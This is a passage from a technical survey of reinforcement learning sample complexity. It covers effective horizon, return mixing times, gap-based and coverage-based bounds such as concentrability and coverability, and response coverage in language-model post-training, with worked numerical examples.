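2. Repeat this m times per sequence and average the total rewards.
3. Keep the first action of the best sequence and move on to the next step.

This takes T²Aᵏm steps, which equals T²Aᴱ for E = k + log_A m. Laidlaw and colleagues define the effective horizon as the smallest E for which the algorithm finds an optimal policy with probability at least 1/2. It is unrelated to the quantity 1/(1−γ) in discounted tasks, which is also called the effective horizon.

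If only one sequence of T actions earns a reward, random play almost never finds it, and E is about T. If every correct action earns 1, E hardly depends on T. This holds even if the agent receives all the rewards at the end, because random play continues to the end. For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, which has three actions, E is at most 10.2. This gives a bound of 1.8 × 10⁸ steps, compared with 10²⁵ in the worst case. PPO and DQN both needed fewer than 1.5 million steps.

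A follow-up made the same tasks random by repeating the previous action with probability 0.25 at each step. For such tasks, Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, replace E with

k + log_A(1/Δ²),

where Δ is the smallest difference in value between the best action and the next best when the learner plans k steps ahead. For four actions, k = 1 and Δ = 0.1, this is 4.3. Their algorithm SQIRL explores at random, fits a neural network to the observed rewards and plans a few steps ahead. It solved 69 tasks, compared with 96 for PPO and 76 for DQN. On the tasks that both solved, its sample sizes had a rank correlation of 0.83 with PPO's. However, they searched for the best k and number of episodes separately for each task, and SQIRL's sample sizes leave out the cost of that search.

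*Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models* (2025) proposes an explanation for these 2023 experiments. It suggests that deep RL approximates a simpler method, which infers what action a given policy would probably have taken if the run turned out well. Its tests use small MDPs. E is another hidden parameter, because none of this work gives the user a way to know it in advance. Computing it requires the full list of states and transitions.

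### Mixing times of billions of steps

In *Continual Learning In Environments With Polynomial Mixing Times*, Riemer, Raparthy and colleagues (2021) measured one of the classical parameters, the return mixing time, which is the number of steps until the average reward settles near its long-run value. They joined seven Atari games into one endless task that switches to a random game every τ steps, and ran policies already trained on the individual games. The return mixing time grew roughly in proportion to the number of games and to τ, which they varied between 1,000 and 30,000.

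Researchers often train on six games for 50 million steps each. Riemer and colleagues extrapolate that, in this setup, the average reward would take about 5 billion steps to settle to within 10 per cent and about 15 billion to settle to within 5 per cent. The extrapolation covers a factor of more than 1,600 in τ. They averaged over starting states, while Kearns and Singh's definition uses the slowest starting state and would give larger values. Kearns and Singh's sample bound grows with the fifth power of the mixing time, so a mixing time of 5 billion steps contributes a factor of about 3 × 10⁴⁸.

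The games can be easier to learn than these numbers imply. A learner that can tell which game is running, and stores what it learns about each game separately, can learn Pong from Pong alone. But training a single neural network on the current game can undo what it learned about the others. Riemer and colleagues attribute this "catastrophic forgetting" to updating long before the mixing time has passed.

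### Gaps and reachability in place of S and A

A worst-case bound allows the same number of samples for every state-action pair. According to *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2026), the best bound for episodes of length T is of order SAT³/ε² episodes. An instance-dependent bound varies the number of samples with how hard each pair is to reach and how clearly one action beats the others.

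Suppose each episode presents the learner with a common case with probability 0.9 or a rare case with probability 0.1, and the learner then chooses between two actions. The better action is worth 0.3 more in the common case and 0.2 more in the rare one. With ε = 0.01, a bound of order 1/ε² for each of the four pairs gives 40,000 episodes. But telling apart two actions whose values differ by Δ takes only about 1/Δ² tries of each, which is 11 in the common case and 25 in the rare one. The 50 tries in the rare case take about 500 episodes, and the same episodes supply more than enough of the common case. (These counts leave out constants and logarithms.)

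Rare states take many episodes to sample, but mistakes in them also reduce the expected return less. If the difference in the rare case were only 0.05, for example, a wrong choice there would reduce the expected return by 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 per episode. This is less than ε, so the learner would not need to identify the better choice.

Al-Marjani, Tirinzoni and Kaufmann (2023), in *Active Coverage for PAC Reinforcement Learning*, make the cost of reaching states exact. Suppose the learner must collect c(s, a) samples of each pair, and let ρ(s, a) be the probability that an episode includes that pair. With failure probability δ, every learner needs on average at least

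(1−δ) × min over ρ of max over (s, a) of c(s, a)/ρ(s, a)

episodes, where the minimum covers every way of acting. (In longer episodes, each step has its own c and ρ.) In the example, no way of acting gives both rare pairs a probability above 0.05, and 25/0.05 = 500. The bound holds even for a learner that already knows all the transition probabilities. Al-Marjani and colleagues nearly match it with an algorithm, which they then use to find good policies with a sample size that depends on the gaps between policies' values.

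The gaps and visiting probabilities depend on the unknown transition probabilities, so they are hidden too. But a learner can benefit from them without being told their values. It computes a confidence interval for each action and stops testing an action once its interval lies below another action's. The user cannot predict how long this will take.

### Function classes

If a state is an image, a learner may never see the same state twice, and a bound containing S is useless. The usual replacement is a class F of candidate functions, each predicting the future reward of every state-action pair. The learner looks for the function that fits the data, and what it observes in one state changes its predictions for others.

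The size of the class then replaces SA. If the rewards and transition probabilities are linear in d known features of each state-action pair, an algorithm needs on the order of d³T⁴/ε² episodes. For d = 20 and T = 100, that is 8 × 10¹¹/ε² episodes, whereas learning a table with a billion states and four actions would take 4 × 10¹⁵/ε².

These guarantees depend on new assumptions about the unknown MDP. Realizability means that F contains the true optimal values. Completeness, a stronger condition, means that for any function f in F, the reward plus the expected value, under f, of the best next action is also a function in F. Without completeness, errors can build up from step to step. Steier writes that completeness can rarely be verified in advance, and suggests checking on held-out data whether prediction errors grow with episode length.

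### A coverage coefficient, worked out

The learner also needs data from the right places. Suppose it cannot act at all and has only a log of episodes that someone else's policy produced. Let μ_t(s, a) be the probability that a logged episode has state s and action a at step t, and let d_t(s, a) be the same probability under an optimal policy. The single-policy concentrability coefficient is

C* = max over t, s and a of d_t(s, a)/μ_t(s, a).

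In the queue example with p = 0.01, suppose the logged policy joined the queue in 2 per cent of episodes and gambled in the rest. Joining is optimal if the deadline is long enough.

| Step | State and action | Optimal policy | Log | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *start*, join | 1 | 0.02 | 50 |
| 2 | *queue*, wait | 1 | 0.02 | 50 |
| 3 | *queue*, wait | 0.99 | 0.0198 | 50 |
| 3 | *goal* | 0.01 | 0.4902 | 0.02 |

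All later ratios are at most 50, so C* is 50. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cites a bound of order ST²C*/ε² samples, so this log has to be 25 times as long as one in which half the episodes join. If the log contains no joins, C* is infinite, and no method can guarantee a better policy than the logged one.

C* plays the same role here as p_min in the test for end components. A user who declares that C* is at most 10 is assuming that the best first action appears in at least a tenth of the episodes. Under that assumption, if 29 episodes contain no join, the learner can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that joining is not optimal. But the true value of C* is 50, so a log of 29 episodes contains no join 56 per cent of the time, and the learner then wrongly rules out the better action.

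The log is not enough to determine C*. In the log, 2 per cent of episodes join, so C* is 50 if joining is best and 1.02 if gambling is best. Steier notes more generally that nobody can compute C* exactly, because its definition contains the unknown optimal policy. Substitutes such as estimated ratios between the two distributions give only a rough check.

Some theorems compare whole runs instead of single steps, which can make the coefficient exponentially larger. Suppose a task has 20 steps with two actions each, the state is the step number, and the log comes from random play. Each correct action has probability 1/2 in the log, so C* is 2. But the full sequence of correct actions has probability 2⁻²⁰, so the coefficient for whole runs is about a million. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) proves that the smaller coefficient is sufficient even if the data record only the outcome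 of each run.

### Coverage without a log

A learner that acts for itself has no log, but a related coefficient still limits how much it must explore. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning*, take the maximum ratio over all policies in a class, instead of only the optimal one, and then choose the distribution μ that makes this maximum as small as possible. They call the result coverability and prove that it equals

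C_cov = max over t of Σ (highest probability with which any policy visits (s, a) at step t),

where the sum runs over all state-action pairs. It is small if different policies mostly visit the same places.

In the queue example, for each of the two actions at step 1, some policy takes it with probability 1, so the sum is 2. At step 2, the sum is 1 for *queue* plus 0.5 each for *goal* and *pit*, which is also 2. The sum is no larger at any later step, so C_cov is 2.

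Xie and colleagues analyse an existing algorithm that keeps all functions in F that fit the data so far and follows the one with the most optimistic prediction. If F is complete and the total reward is at most 1, the algorithm needs on the order of

T² · C_cov · ln|F| / ε²

episodes, up to further logarithms. For T = 300, a million functions and ε = 0.1, that is 2.5 × 10⁸. The learner does not have to know C_cov, or the distribution μ that attains it, but the user cannot compute the bound without it.

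Coverability is never larger than SA, and it can be much smaller. If the learner sees images, coverability depends only on the underlying states. A background video that the actions don't affect does not increase it, but can make the mixing time very long. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) is one of several recent papers that use coverability to bound the sample size for large function classes.

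Slow tasks still make the bound large, because the delay now enters through the deadline T. If the queue's exit has probability 0.0001, C_cov is still 2, but T must be at least 6,933 for joining to be the better choice, and the bound grows with T².

Xie and colleagues prove that C* cannot replace C_cov for a learner that explores. Every MDP has a distribution with C* = 1, the one that the optimal policy itself produces, so the existence of such a distribution does not indicate how hard that policy is to find.

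### Language models

Recent papers apply coverage to the training of language models, where a prompt serves as the state and a complete response as the action. Training starts from a base model that can already produce many good responses. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, measure its response coverage by

C = average over prompts of 1/(probability of a best response).

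If the model gives a best response with probability 0.5 on half the prompts and 0.01 on the other half, C is (2 + 100)/2 = 51. The simplest way to use the model is to draw N responses and keep the one with the highest reward. The probability that none of the N is a best response is at most C/N, which is 0.1 for N = 510. The actual probability in this example is about 0.003.

C is as hard to bound from data as p_min, because a correct response that has not yet appeared may be rare or impossible.

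*Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) calls coverage "a form of hidden knowledge" and gives an algorithm that explores efficiently, in both samples and computation, if the model has enough of it. Experiments in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) support the idea that coverage matters. Models were first trained to make a target output more or less likely, then trained by reinforcement learning with a reward only for that output. Models that almost never produced the target learned nothing. On a mathematics task, a model that had seen the correct derivation reached about 85 per cent exact matches, while the unmodified model stalled near 10 per cent.

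Good coverage at the start is not always enough, because the policy that generates the samples changes during training. Huang and colleagues construct a task with one prompt, where C is initially at most 6, and train on it with REINFORCE, a basic method that adjusts the policy in the direction that increases expected reward. Expected reward rises throughout, but the probability of the best response first falls until C is exponential in 1/√ε. The learner then needs exponentially many steps to recover. This happens even with exact gradients, so more samples would not help.

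Penalising the policy for moving away from the base model does not prevent the collapse, because the penalty must be weak enough to let the policy improve. Huang and colleagues show that penalising the distance from a recent version of the policy works better. For a simplified class of models, the total number of samples and training steps then depends on the coverage of the base model alone. The collapse is a worst-case result. Huang and colleagues expect it to occur in practical training too, but do not prove this.

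### Loose bounds or easy tasks?

The gap between theory and practice may exist because the bounds are loose. Much of the evidence in earlier sections supports this. The upper and lower bounds for discounted reward differ by a factor of about 200 million in one case, and ω-PAC typically succeeded with far fewer samples than its formula requires. Better proofs could reduce these numbers without new assumptions.

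The other reading is that hard cases exist but typical tasks are easier. Lower bounds show that random exploration must take exponentially long in the second corridor, and that the dependence on p in the rare-exit example is unavoidable. The comparison across 155 tasks also supports this reading, since the R-MAX bound was about the right size but failed to rank the tasks by difficulty. Predicting difficulty required a different property of the task. A natural next step would be to extend gap-based bounds to function classes, which Steier describes as almost entirely unexplored.

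Typical values depend on the collection of tasks, though, and researchers choose benchmarks partly because algorithms can make progress on them. The original 155 tasks are deterministic, so p_min is 1 in all of them, and in the randomised versions no transition has a probability below 0.25. Success on these tasks is therefore no evidence that a learner would notice a failure that happens once in a million steps.
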